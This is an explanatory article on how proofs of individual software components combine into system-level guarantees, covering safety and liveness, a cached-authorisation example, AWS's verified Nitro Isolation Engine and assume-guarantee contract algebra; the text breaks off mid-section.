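# From verified components to system-level safety: the compositionality problem in formal verification

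## What a component proof says and what a system guarantee needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware does what a precise description requires. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and the software that keeps customers apart in a cloud data centre. Most of these proofs concern a single component, which is a part of a system with its own code and its own description of what that code must do. The people who rely on the system need a system-level guarantee, which is a proved property of all the components running together in their environment. Composition derives a property of the whole system from the properties of its components and stated conditions on how they fit together.

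Systems are verified in parts because verification takes so much effort. The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts a kernel of this kind at about ten thousand lines of code, against some 20 million for the Linux kernel. Verifying seL4 took roughly 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). If effort grew in proportion to size, verifying Linux would take 40,000 person-years, and the real figure would probably be higher. AI has since greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. The same essay describes a 7,800-line proof that an AI coding agent produced in about four days. But proving more components does not prove the whole system unless someone can also justify combining them.

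### Specifications, models and proofs

A specification is a mathematical statement of what a component or system must do, and it can be short. For example, the authorisation engine at Amazon Web Services (AWS) decides about a billion times a second whether to allow a request to one of its cloud services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues give the core of the engine's specification in three lines in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. The answer is an explicit deny if any matching policy forbids the request, an allow if none forbids it and at least one allows it, and an implicit deny otherwise. The fast code that computes this answer is 2,751 lines long.

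A specification for ordinary code often consists of a precondition, which must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition, which is then true when it finishes. For example, binary search finds an item by repeatedly halving a list. Its precondition is that the list is in ascending order, and its postcondition is that the result is the item's position if the item is in the list. If the list is unsorted, the routine may return a wrong result without violating its specification.

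A proof is about a mathematical model of the component's behavior, not the physical machine. *Composition* (Lamport, 1998) uses the example of a digital clock that shows only the hour. The model has one variable, *hr*, which starts at some whole number from 1 to 12. When the display changes, 12 becomes 1 and any other value goes up by one. The proof that the clock never shows 13 uses an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is that *hr* is a whole number from 1 to 12. It holds at the start, and if it holds before a step it holds after the step, so it holds however long the clock runs, and there is no need to check each possible run separately.

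Invariants matter just as much when a proof compares two descriptions of a system. Lamport's second clock, which also shows minutes, computes the next hour as (*hr* mod 12) + 1. This formula agrees with the first clock's rule for every hour on a clock face, but for 25 it gives 2 while the first clock's rule gives 26. The proof that the second clock implements the first therefore works only if the invariant rules out 25. This relation, in which a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more concrete one, is called refinement.

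People make mistakes in such arguments, and proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so they use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Lean are the common ones. As Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains, the usual safeguard is that only a small part of the program, its kernel, can create a theorem. A bug outside the kernel should therefore not let an invalid proof through, though it may block a valid one.

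A test runs the code on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every state and every input of the model. Saidi draws this contrast in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, which announces Amazon's proof of isolation between virtual machines. Before launching their new authorisation engine, Chakarov and colleagues compared it with the old one on 10^15 real requests, about twelve days of the engine's full traffic. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, so 10^15 tests would cover about three in every 10^24 of them.

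But the comparison with live traffic exposed corner cases in which the specification failed to capture what the old engine did. AWS engineers had already proved 52 facts about that specification, including that a deny always overrides an allow, yet they still compared eight versions of the engine on live traffic before the last one matched. Proof could not have shown whether the specification captured the old engine's behavior, because it took the specification as given. The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the seL4 microkernel, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

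The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, whether proved or assumed. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reduces it to the specification and the proof checker for software that a verified compiler has translated. Heiser's list for seL4 also includes the hardware, and his list is better because a processor that does not execute instructions as the model describes can break any program, verified or not.

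### Safety and liveness

The properties that people prove about running systems fall into two classes, and the rules for joining components differ for each class. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A safety property requires that nothing bad happens. More exactly, any run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, in the sense that every partial run has some continuation that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety proofs use invariants, while liveness proofs must show that the system keeps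 getting closer to its goal.

Safety and liveness properties are of little use without each other. For example, a file server that never hands out a file satisfies the safety property "nobody receives a file they may not read". Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "A withdrawn permission eventually stops working" is a liveness property, and no finite log can prove that it was violated. If the permission must stop working within 60 seconds, this becomes a safety property, because a log can show the permission still working after the deadline.

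A safety property is much narrower than safety in the everyday sense, which *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) describes as causing no harm to the public. For example, "the clock never shows 13" is a safety property, even though a clock that showed 13 would not endanger anyone.

### Composition as an inference

Stripped down, composition is an inference with three premises:

- Component 1 satisfies P1.
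- Component 2 satisfies P2.
- A side condition holds.
- Therefore components 1 and 2 together satisfy P.

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the standard side condition for two programs that run one after the other: the postcondition of the first must imply the precondition of the second. The precondition of the whole must also imply that of the first program, and the postcondition of the second must imply that of the whole. Suppose the first program sorts a list and the second is the halving search described above. If the first program's postcondition is "the list is in ascending order", the two fit, and the pair will find any item in any list. If the first program sorts in descending order, both proofs remain valid, but the pair fails because the side condition, which neither component's proof has to cover, is false.

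Components that run side by side are harder, because each is always part of the other's environment. In Abadi and Lamport's example of a shared memory register, a component that reads while the other is halfway through writing may get a completely arbitrary value, and no condition on the starting state can exclude that. The two components must follow a shared protocol throughout the run. Liveness requirements cause a further problem when they depend on each other. If each of two components must eventually send a signal provided that the other does, both can wait forever and still meet their specifications.

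Rushby argues that these things go wrong because a system has properties and behaviours distinct from those of its components. He says engineers predict the whole from the parts quite well "most of the time", which is good enough for a music player. They do less well with properties that must hold all the time, and investigators of a failure generally find some interaction that nobody had expected. According to Rushby, this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines, not the components inside them.

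### A file store and a withdrawn permission

Suppose a company keeps its documents in a file store. The file store checks each read request with an authorisation service, which looks up the company's access policy and returns yes or no. Lookups are slow, so the service caches recent answers and may reuse each one for up to 60 seconds.

Engineers have proved both components correct. Their specifications are:

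- *File store:* it releases a file to a user only if the authorisation service has returned yes for that request.
- *Authorisation service:* it returns yes only if the policy allowed the access at some moment in the previous 60 seconds.

The two components run in separate virtual machines on one physical computer, managed by software called a hypervisor. Engineers have also verified the hypervisor's isolation, which means neither virtual machine can read or change the other's private state except through channels the hypervisor's configuration permits.

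The company wants a user to receive a file only if the policy allows it at the moment of release. At 9:00:00 Alice opens the payroll file. The policy allows it, and the service caches the yes. At 9:00:10 an administrator withdraws her permission. At 9:00:40 Alice asks for the file again. The service returns the cached yes, which is now 40 seconds old, and the file store releases the file. She can keep reading it until the cached answer expires at 9:01:00.

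Every component met its specification. The file store had received a yes from the service, and the policy had allowed the access within the previous minute. Proving the property the company wants requires the side condition that whenever the service returns yes, the policy allows the access at that moment. The service's specification does not guarantee this. The two proofs do support a weaker property that allows for a delay, and a calculation with contracts makes that property exact.

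Isolation does not help here. Rushby divides unexpected interactions into those that use an unanticipated pathway and those in which something unanticipated travels along a known pathway. Isolation prevents the first kind, but the stale yes is the second kind, because it travels along the channel the designers intended. Noninterference is a stronger property, which SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes as one domain's actions having no influence on what another domain later sees. It would be the wrong requirement between these two machines, because the authorisation service exists to influence the file store.

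Sixty seconds is, if anything, short. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, keeps a positive answer from an external authorisation service for five minutes by default, according to its documentation (2024). AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* warns that a change to permissions may not be visible until previously cached data times out, and Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that users might still be able to use a role after it is withdrawn. These are documented design choices that let a worldwide service answer quickly. A proved authorisation engine does not remove the issue. The specification that Chakarov and colleagues verified relates the answer to the request and the list of policies that the engine receives. Whether that list is up to date depends on the code that fetched it.

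### The four-step argument

Anyone who argues from verified components to a safe system is relying, usually without spelling it out, on four steps:

1. The parts are proved: each component satisfies its specification.
2. A sound rule combines them: the system-level property follows from the component properties, and the rule's side conditions hold.
3. The assumptions hold in reality: the actual hardware, networks and people behave as the proofs suppose.
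4. The resulting property amounts to safety: if it holds, the harm that people care about does not occur.

All four steps have to succeed, and extra rigour in one does not make up for a gap in another. A proof assistant can check the first two but not the third, because some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world always remains, and people must validate it by other means, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The fourth is a judgement about what counts as harm.

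The step at which the file store's argument fails depends on how its owners state the property they want. If they want no reading at all after a permission ends, the argument fails at step 2, because the side condition is false. If they accept a limit of 60 seconds, step 2 succeeds, but the argument can still fail at step 3 or step 4. The service needs a clock to tell how old a cached answer is, and if that clock runs at half speed, the 60 seconds become two minutes even though every proof still holds. That would be a failure at step 3. Even with an accurate clock, the argument fails at step 4 if a minute of leftover access is enough to do harm. It probably isn't when someone has merely moved to another project, but an employee who has just been dismissed and has a script ready may have time to copy the whole payroll.

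## What Amazon proved about isolation between virtual machines

The file store and the authorisation service share a physical computer, and their owners rely on a verified hypervisor to keep them apart. In June 2026 Amazon launched the Nitro Isolation Engine on EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, for all machines that run on its new Graviton5 processor. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the engine is the critical component of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported the launch as "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines", which is broader than what AWS has proved.

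### Why Amazon split the hypervisor

A hypervisor separates virtual machines (guests) largely by controlling memory. The operating system inside a guest works with addresses that look like physical ones. The processor translates each of them into a real address using a second table that the guest cannot change. If two guests' tables have no page of real memory in common, neither guest can address the other's memory. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), which announced the proof to researchers, names control of these "Stage Two" tables as the engine's main means of isolation.

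The Nitro Hypervisor has enforced isolation on EC2 since 2017, but it also contains business logic, device drivers and AWS-specific features, and its designers did not have verification in mind. Amazon's engineers therefore put the isolation logic into a small new component written in Rust. They followed the idea of a separation kernel, a term Rushby introduced in 1981 for a minimal component whose only task is to enforce isolation. A separation kernel does not decide which virtual machines to run or how much memory each one gets.

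The Nitro Hypervisor still creates guests, schedules them and moves them between servers, but it no longer has the privilege to access a guest's state directly. It must instead send the engine a request, known as a hypercall, and the engine checks every request before acting on it. Saidi adds that the same restriction applies to a guest's memory, processor registers and input and output devices.

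Suppose a bug in the hypervisor's allocation code makes it try to give a new guest a page that another guest is using. In the old design, the hypervisor would have written the table entry itself, and the two guests would have shared the page. In the new design, the engine has to reject the request, so proving isolation doesn't require proving the allocation code correct. But the hypervisor still controls scheduling, so it could deny a guest processor time for an hour without violating isolation.

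### From Rust code to contracts

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that leaves out features that make proofs hard, such as dynamic dispatch. With dynamic dispatch, a program chooses which function to call as it runs, so a proof has to consider every function it might choose. The engineers defined the meaning of μRust through a shallow embedding in Isabelle/HOL. Each μRust program becomes an expression in Isabelle's own logic, so Isabelle's existing theorems and tools apply to it directly. The embedding is part of AutoCorrode, a library Amazon open-sourced in 2025. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, AutoCorrode's model of a program allows for exceptions, function calls and pauses in which the program hands a request to its environment.

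The Isabelle proof is about this embedded program, but the server runs machine code that the Rust compiler produced. So Saidi lists the compiler's correctness among the proof's assumptions.

Each function in the engine has a contract consisting of a precondition and a postcondition on the state of the system. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that asks the engine to switch it on, even though it must already be on to send the request. The contract requires the engine to return the error code *AlreadyOn* and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The second requirement matters more for isolation, because without it an engine could return the error code, overwrite another guest's memory and still satisfy the contract.

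"Everything else stays the same" is awkward to prove for programs that use pointers, because two pointers may lead to the same place. If *p* and *q* point to the same memory cell, writing through *p* changes what a later read through *q* returns. Separation logic, in which Amazon's engineers wrote the contracts, deals with this by adding an operator. The formula P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q. Write {P} C {Q} for the claim that code C, started in a state that satisfies P, ends in one that satisfies Q. The logic's frame rule is then:

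- If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}.

For example, if code changes one cell from 5 to 6 and a separate cell contains 9, that cell still contains 9 afterwards. Whoever verified the code did not have to mention the other cell or know that it existed. This is composition on a small scale, and its side condition is that the two cells are separate. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes the proof as compositional in this general sense: "Each module proven independently, then composed".

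Amazon's contracts require total correctness, which means that from every state that satisfies the precondition, the program terminates in a state that satisfies the postcondition. Partial correctness is weaker because it requires the right result only if the program terminates, so a program that loops forever meets every partial-correctness contract. Total correctness also excludes crashes and memory errors. For example, a Rust program that tries to take a value out of an empty container stops with an error before it reaches the required final state, so the proof has to show that the container is never empty at that point.

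To prove that a function meets its contract, the engineers work backwards from the postcondition. For each operation they compute the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the state beforehand that guarantees the required result. Amazon Science's example is the expression *x* + *y*, whose weakest precondition is that the sum does not overflow the space the computer has for it. The proof must then show that the contract's precondition implies the computed one.

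A made-up function shows how this works over several steps. The function receives the start and length of a memory region and must either return an error or compute an end address no greater than *M*, the highest valid address:

1. If *length* > *M* − *start*, return an error.
2. Otherwise, set *end* to *start* + *length*.

We work backwards from line 2, which requires *start* + *length* ≤ *M*. This condition also rules out overflow. It always holds at line 2, because the program gets there only if *length* ≤ *M* − *start*. The subtraction in line 1 must not go below zero, so line 1 requires *start* ≤ *M*. Nothing in the function establishes this, so it is the weakest precondition of the whole function.

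Whether the function is acceptable depends on who calls it. If other engine code calls it and has already checked *start*, the contract may include *start* ≤ *M* as a precondition. If the number comes straight from the hypervisor, which may be faulty, the function needs another check. A proof that assumed *start* ≤ *M* there would be valid but nearly worthless, because the hypervisor could violate the assumption. The preconditions of the outermost calls therefore need the closest review in the engine's specification.

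### Secrecy and integrity

A contract describes one call, but an attacker can make many calls and compare the results. Amazon's engineers therefore wrote a more abstract specification in which each hypercall is a single atomic transition between system states. They connected it to the detailed contracts by refinement and stated confidentiality and integrity at the abstract level, where there is far less detail to reason about.

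The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. It starts with a definition of which states an observer can tell apart. If two states look the same to the observer before a step, they must look the same after it. By induction, as with the clock's invariant, they then look the same after any number of steps.

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines, each of which has a public register and a private one. The observer sees only the public register. Suppose the program is "if the private register contains 1, set the public register to 1", and the machines start with these values:

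| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Public register before | 0 | 0 |
| Private register before | 0 | 1 |
| Public register after | 0 | 1 |
| Private register after | 0 | 1 |

Before the program runs, the observer cannot tell the machines apart. Afterwards, the public registers differ, and an observer who knows the program can work out both private values. The leak appears only when one compares the two runs, since a program may legitimately put either 0 or 1 in a public register. A program that always sets the public register to 1 would pass the test, because the machines would still look alike.

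The same test shows why the engine must erase memory before reusing it. Amazon Science lists this erasure among the consequences of the theorems. Two states that differ only in what guest A has stored on a page look the same to guest B, because B cannot see the page. If A then shuts down and the engine gives the page to B without erasing it, B sees different contents in the two cases, and the proof fails at that step.

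A secrecy theorem covers only the signals that its observer can see. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, a 2026 tutorial at the programming languages conference PLDI, states that secrecy holds "with respect to a definition of an observer". Chong and Dockins, in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, call their definition "expansive", which is better for customers because the theorem is stronger when the observer sees more. If the model leaves out how long an operation takes, for example, the theorem doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

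The theorem also deliberately allows some information to leave a guest. Chong and Dockins prove indistinguishability "up to permitted declassification flows". Some of these flows are unavoidable, since a guest has to reveal any request it makes. In the register example, one could permit the program to reveal whether the private register contains 1. The leaking program would then pass, because the test would compare only machines that agree on this. Judging the theorem's strength therefore requires the list of permitted flows as well as the definition of the observer.

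Integrity is simpler. Mulligan states it as the safety property that operations modifying one virtual machine do not affect the private state of any other. One can check this on a single run by comparing the state before and after each step. Integrity does not imply confidentiality, since the program in the example leaks private data without changing a private register.

### The locks and the Isabelle proof

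Graviton5 has 192 cores, and several can execute engine code at the same time. The abstract specification treats each hypercall as one indivisible step, but the real engine takes many smaller steps. If the engine added a page to B's table even a microsecond before erasing the page, B could read A's old data from another core in between, and it would be false to describe the hypercall as a single step.

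Programs usually prevent this with locks, which make other cores wait until the current one has finished. Mulligan reports that AWS verified the engine's ticket locks, mutexes and barriers with two other tools, Iris and Verus. (A ticket lock serves cores in the order they requested it.) Iris is a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs inside the proof assistant Rocq. Verus is an open-source tool that automatically checks Rust code against a specification. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports its use on "key components" of the engine.

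In separation logic, the standard way to connect these results to the Isabelle proof is an invariant that belongs to the lock. For the engine, it might be "no page appears in two guests' tables". A core that acquires the lock may rely on the invariant and may break it while working, but must restore it before releasing the lock. If all shared data has such a lock, and the engine never touches the data without holding its lock, other cores never see the half-finished state.

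A theorem about the whole engine would have to combine these pieces. The property proved for the lock in Iris or Verus must imply the property that the Isabelle proof uses. Isabelle cannot check a proof from Rocq or Verus, so someone must either repeat the argument in Isabelle or compare the two statements by reading them. The lock proof must also account for Arm processors such as Graviton5, on which one core's writes can become visible to other cores out of order. The proof of SeKVM, an earlier verified hypervisor, had to account for this too.

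Two calls that each terminate when they run alone can wait for each other forever if they take the same two locks in opposite orders. Proving that concurrent calls terminate therefore also requires an argument about all the calls together, for instance that they all take the locks in the same order.

Mulligan presents the lock proofs as an addition to the Isabelle results and does not describe a theorem that joins them. In June 2026, Amazon Science left concurrent code to future posts. The engineers may well have a careful argument for the connection. But joining the two sets of proofs requires the second of the four steps, a sound rule that combines the parts, even within what most people would regard as a single verified component.

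### How much of the engine the proof covers

The model and proof came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026, an increase of 27 percent in six months. That is similar in scale to the proof of seL4. When it was about a quarter of a million lines long, Isabelle could check all of it in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to Amazon Science's earlier article on Isabelle/HOL. The line count is a measure of effort, though, and AWS's statements about coverage differ:

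| Source | Stated coverage |
|---|---|
| Mulligan, December 2025 | "all operations", with virtual machine creation, memory mapping and abort handling as examples |
| Saidi, June 2026 | the hypercalls that bring up, run and tear down a virtual machine |
| Chong and colleagues, 2026 | core machine-management hypercalls, guest power management, various utility hypercalls, and a subset of abort handling |

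Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave the most exact account of what the proof covers in the abstract of a talk at ITP 2026, a conference on interactive theorem proving. The proof covers only some of the ways the engine handles aborts, which are the processor's signals that a memory access has failed. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices, a class that includes network and storage hardware, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers hardware signals to guests. The abstract also contains the phrase "all operations", which is consistent with these limits if it means all operations that the proof has reached so far. The narrower description is the one to rely on.

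The missing parts matter more than their size suggests, because the isolation theorem is an induction over steps. If the sixth of ten operations connects a network device to a guest, the proof covers the first five. It covers the last four only if the sixth leaves the engine's tables in a state that satisfies the invariants, which nobody has yet proved. A device can often read and write memory directly, so a mistake there could expose another guest's data even if every verified call is correct. Saidi allows for this by saying that isolation holds "for any sequence of events covered by the verification", but practically every rented machine uses a network or a disk.

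AWS relies on testing for the unproved operations, as Saidi acknowledges. Mulligan mentions tests that check general properties on many generated inputs, and Kani, a tool that examines all executions of a piece of Rust code up to a fixed limit. Amazon's engineers also used Isabelle to turn their specifications into runnable code for conformance tests. These checks provide strong evidence by the normal standards of the industry, and Rust prevents many memory errors.

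The proof also assumes that the hardware and compiler are correct, according to Saidi, who refers readers to a white paper for the details. The earlier article on Isabelle/HOL adds that the verification starts from a specification of the Graviton5 architecture. That specification could be wrong. Mulligan says that crashes and memory errors are ruled out if "our modelling assumptions are accurate", and the same condition applies to the other theorems.

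Outsiders have had limited means of checking any of this. In June 2026 Saidi announced a plan to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. AutoCorrode is public, but it contains the general tools, not the engine's proof. Wilson also cites a review of the Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group, but that review dates from 2023. AWS's summary of it covers topics such as whether employees can reach customer data and whether the system logs administrative access.

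### What a customer may infer

If the assumptions hold and the lock proofs fit the Isabelle proof, a customer with a Graviton5 machine may infer the following about the operations that the proof covers:

- They do not let another guest learn the machine's private data by any means that the model's observer can see, apart from the permitted flows.
- When they act on another guest, they do not change this machine's private state.
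- They finish and give the specified result, without crashes or memory errors.
- A faulty request from the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor does not change any of this.

The customer may not infer that:

- AWS has proved the whole engine. Device management, the virtual interrupt controller and part of abort handling were still outside the proof in the 2026 abstract.
- The proof extends to the rest of the server. AWS's description of the Nitro System includes separate cards for input and output and a security chip that protects the firmware. Wilson (2026) mentions proofs about early boot firmware and about one part of the Nitro Controller, but these are separate results.
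- Other AWS products have the same guarantee. In November 2026 AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which run each workload in its own small virtual machine. The software that separates them is Firecracker, as InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) explains, and the theorems about the engine do not cover it.
- The machine will keep running. The theorems concern secrecy, integrity and the result of each call, and the unverified hypervisor still decides which guest gets the processor.
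- The software inside the machine is secure. On a Graviton5 server, Alice would still get the payroll file.

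## Joining components by contracts

Alice can still read the payroll file after losing her permission because the two specifications together allow it. Working out what they guarantee together requires rules for components that run concurrently, and most such rules start from contracts. Each contract in Amazon's proof covered one function call. For a component that keeps running, a contract is a pair (A, G), meaning that the component delivers the guarantee G if the environment satisfies the assumption A. Both A and G are properties of whole runs, so an assumption, unlike a precondition, can restrict what the environment does at any moment.

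### Refinement and composition

If a property is a set of runs, as Alpern and Schneider proposed, contracts obey a simple algebra. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) restate its formulas in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*. The formulas come from Benveniste et al. and Incer Romeo et al. In them, ∩ means both properties hold, ∪ means at least one holds, and ¬A is the set of runs in which A fails.

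A contract (A, G) requires nothing of a component in runs where the assumption A fails. Adding all such runs to the guarantee G therefore does not change which components meet the contract. The result, (A, G ∪ ¬A), is the contract's saturated form. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) includes saturation in its definition of a contract by requiring that every run satisfy A or G or both.

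A saturated contract (A₁, G₁) refines another, (A₂, G₂), if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. This means that the first contract allows every environment the second allows and guarantees at least as much. An authorisation service whose answers are at most 30 seconds old can therefore replace one whose answers may be up to 60 seconds old, if it makes no additional assumptions.

The composition of two saturated contracts has:

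- the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂
- the assumption (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second half of the assumption is needed because each component is part of the other's environment, so one may already guarantee what the other assumes. The combined assumption excludes only those runs in which both components meet their guarantees and an assumption still fails, and whoever uses the pair has to prevent only these runs. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) describes the result as the tightest contract that the combined components obey, and credits the algebra to Negulescu, who devised it for concurrent programs.

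### Why access ends within 65 seconds

The file store's specification has so far left out how long a read takes. Suppose that the store abandons any read it has not finished within 5 seconds. The two contracts are then:

- *Authorisation service.* It assumes that the policy database answers each lookup with the policy in force at that moment, and that its own clock is accurate. It guarantees that every answer is a yes or a no, and that the policy allowed the access at some moment in the 60 seconds before each yes.
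- *File store.* It assumes that every answer is a yes or a no, and that its own clock is accurate. It guarantees that it sends data only in the 5 seconds after a yes for that request.

Now suppose the store sends some data at time *u*:

1. By the store's guarantee, the service returned a yes at some time *t*, and *t* ≥ *u* − 5.
2. By the service's guarantee, the policy allowed the access at some time *s*, and *s* ≥ *t* − 60.
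3. Therefore *s* ≥ *u* − 65.

If an administrator withdraws the permission at time *r* and nobody restores it, *s* cannot be later than *r*, so *u* ≤ *r* + 65 and all access ends within 65 seconds of the withdrawal.

No bound below 65 seconds follows from these two contracts, because they allow runs that come arbitrarily close to 65 seconds. Suppose the service looks up Alice's permission just before the administrator withdraws it at 9:00:10. The service may still return the cached yes just before 9:01:10, and the store may then send data until just before 9:01:15, without either component breaking its contract.

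The composed contract still assumes an accurate database and accurate clocks. It no longer needs the store's assumption about the form of the answers, because the service guarantees it. The calculation also assumes that answers arrive instantly. If a message can take 2 seconds to arrive, the bound becomes 67 seconds.

### Working out what a missing component must do

The same algebra can run backwards. Suppose the company wants access to end within 30 seconds and intends to keep the file store. The requirement on a new authorisation service is the quotient of the system's contract (A, G) by the store's contract (A₂, G₂), which has:

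- the assumption A ∩ G₂
- the guarantee (G ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₂)

The new service may assume whatever the whole system may assume, and also that the store keeps its guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and satisfy the store's assumption. The last part of the formula only saturates the contract. In this example, the quotient requires answers at most 25 seconds old. The quotient is the most permissive requirement that works, and *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) adds that anything that refines it works too, so a service whose answers are at most 10 seconds old would also work.

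The quotient also requires every answer to be a yes or a no, which the company never asked for. Damera and colleagues argue that people tend to leave out such conditions when they write requirements by hand. They compute quotients to give complete requirements to AI agents that write components. In their example, a warehouse robot's perception software reports where people are to within a stated error only while the robot turns slowly. A controller that turns the robot fast can therefore meet its own requirement but make the position reports inaccurate and the robot unsafe. Unit tests miss this if they replace the perception software with an ideal stand-in that works at any turning speed.

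If the company requires access to stop at once, the quotient shows that a fresher cache won't help. The service could approve access only if the policy were going to keep allowing it for as long as the store might send data, which is up to 5 seconds. No service can guarantee that unless it can delay withdrawals until open reads have finished. Otherwise, the only service that meets the requirement is one that never approves access.

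Composition can also expose an unstated condition. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, give the example of an emergency-braking system in which a supervisor sends speed commands to a vehicle. When the road is clear, the supervisor may choose any speed from *d*/10 to *d*/5 metres per second, where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. In its moving mode, the vehicle accepts only commands of at least 2 metres per second. At 18 metres, the supervisor may command 1.8 metres per second, which violates the vehicle's assumption. The composed contract therefore adds the assumption that the road counts as clear only if the nearest obstacle is at least 20 metres away.

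But under the supervisor's contract, the road already counts as clear when an obstacle is more than 15 metres away. The two conditions together require that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away, which is impossible to guarantee on a real road. The composed contract is still mathematically correct, but an engineer who saw this should change one of the components instead of accepting the assumption. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so this isn't a fault in an actual car.

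### When each component assumes the other's guarantee

In many systems, two components depend on each other, and each assumes exactly what the other guarantees. Concluding from this that both guarantees hold is circular reasoning, but it is valid for some properties.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explain the difference with two small processes. Process C controls the variable *c* and repeatedly sets it to the value of *d*. Process D controls *d* and repeatedly sets it to the value of *c*. Both variables start at 0. C guarantees that *c* is always 0 if *d* is always 0, and D guarantees the converse. When they run together, both variables stay at 0.

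The composition formula is too weak to prove this. In a hypothetical run where both variables become 1, both assumptions fail, so both saturated guarantees hold automatically. Under the formula, only the environment can prevent this run, but there is no environment besides C and D. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) describe the general problem in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*: such contracts can admit behaviour in which each side breaks its guarantee because the other has broken its assumption.

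The solution is to read the contract step by step. For every *n*, if the environment has satisfied the assumption through step *n*, the component must satisfy the guarantee through step *n* + 1. Abadi and Lamport used a plain "if A then G" in earlier work but dropped it because it allows a component to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. The stricter reading rules out no real component, since a real component's behavior cannot depend on a future violation by its environment.

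The proof is now an induction:

1. At the start, *c* and *d* are both 0.
2. Suppose both have been 0 through step *n*. C's assumption has held through step *n*, so *c* is 0 through step *n* + 1. By the same argument, so is *d*.
3. Therefore both are 0 at every step.

The first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its contract forbids. The argument depends on there being a first moment at which something goes wrong, and every violation of a safety property has one. *A Logical View of Composition* cites Misra and Chandy's 1981 work as one source of this kind of composition principle.

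Lamport gives a general version for two components. Written with unsaturated guarantees, it is:

- If A ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ G, then components that meet (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) together meet (A, G).

This simple form is valid only for safety properties, and it needs conditions on which component changes which variables. These conditions can matter even in easy cases. Abadi and Lamport join two queues that hold *N* items each and expect a queue that holds 2*N* + 1, because the channel between them holds one more item. Their first attempt fails because the first queue can accept an item in the same step as the second delivers one, while their description of the large queue allows only one of these events at a time. They have to assume that different components never change their outputs simultaneously.

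The circular argument fails for liveness. In the same example, C can instead guarantee that *c* eventually equals 1 if *d* eventually does, and D can guarantee the converse. Both processes meet these contracts because each keeps copying the other's variable. But when they run together, each copies the other's 0, and both variables stay at 0 forever. The induction fails because neither process violates its guarantee at any particular step.

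Setting a deadline turns this into a safety property and exposes the error. Suppose C must set *c* to 1 by step 10 if *d* becomes 1 by step 10. At step 9, *d* has not yet missed its deadline, so the step-by-step contract requires C to meet its own deadline at step 10. A process that only copies *d* cannot guarantee this, because if *d* is still 0 at step 9, *c* will be 0 at step 10. C therefore fails its own component proof before the two components are combined.

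There are other ways to handle liveness. Abadi and Lamport recommend restricting assumptions to safety properties and stating any liveness condition in the guarantee. Tsay gives composition rules that permit liveness in assumptions. Another option is to prove the properties in a fixed order. The circular rule in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) starts with a property that the second component satisfies without help from the first. Given this property, the first component satisfies another, and given that one, the second component satisfies the goal. The proof uses the second component twice, but no property depends on itself.

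Kanno and colleagues use whole-run contracts to divide a requirement on a network among groups of controllers. They prove that the division is correct if and only if each group's guarantee covers what its neighbours assume about it and the graph of dependencies has no cycle. They avoid the step-by-step reading because it requires controllers that keep their guarantees one step longer than their assumptions hold, and they know of no method for building such controllers for every specification in their logic.

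### Threads that share memory

Threads of one program can interfere without sending any messages, because one may change memory that another is about to read. The easiest case is two threads that use different memory. The frame rule of separation logic lets a proof ignore any memory that the code doesn't touch, and it has a counterpart for threads that run at the same time:

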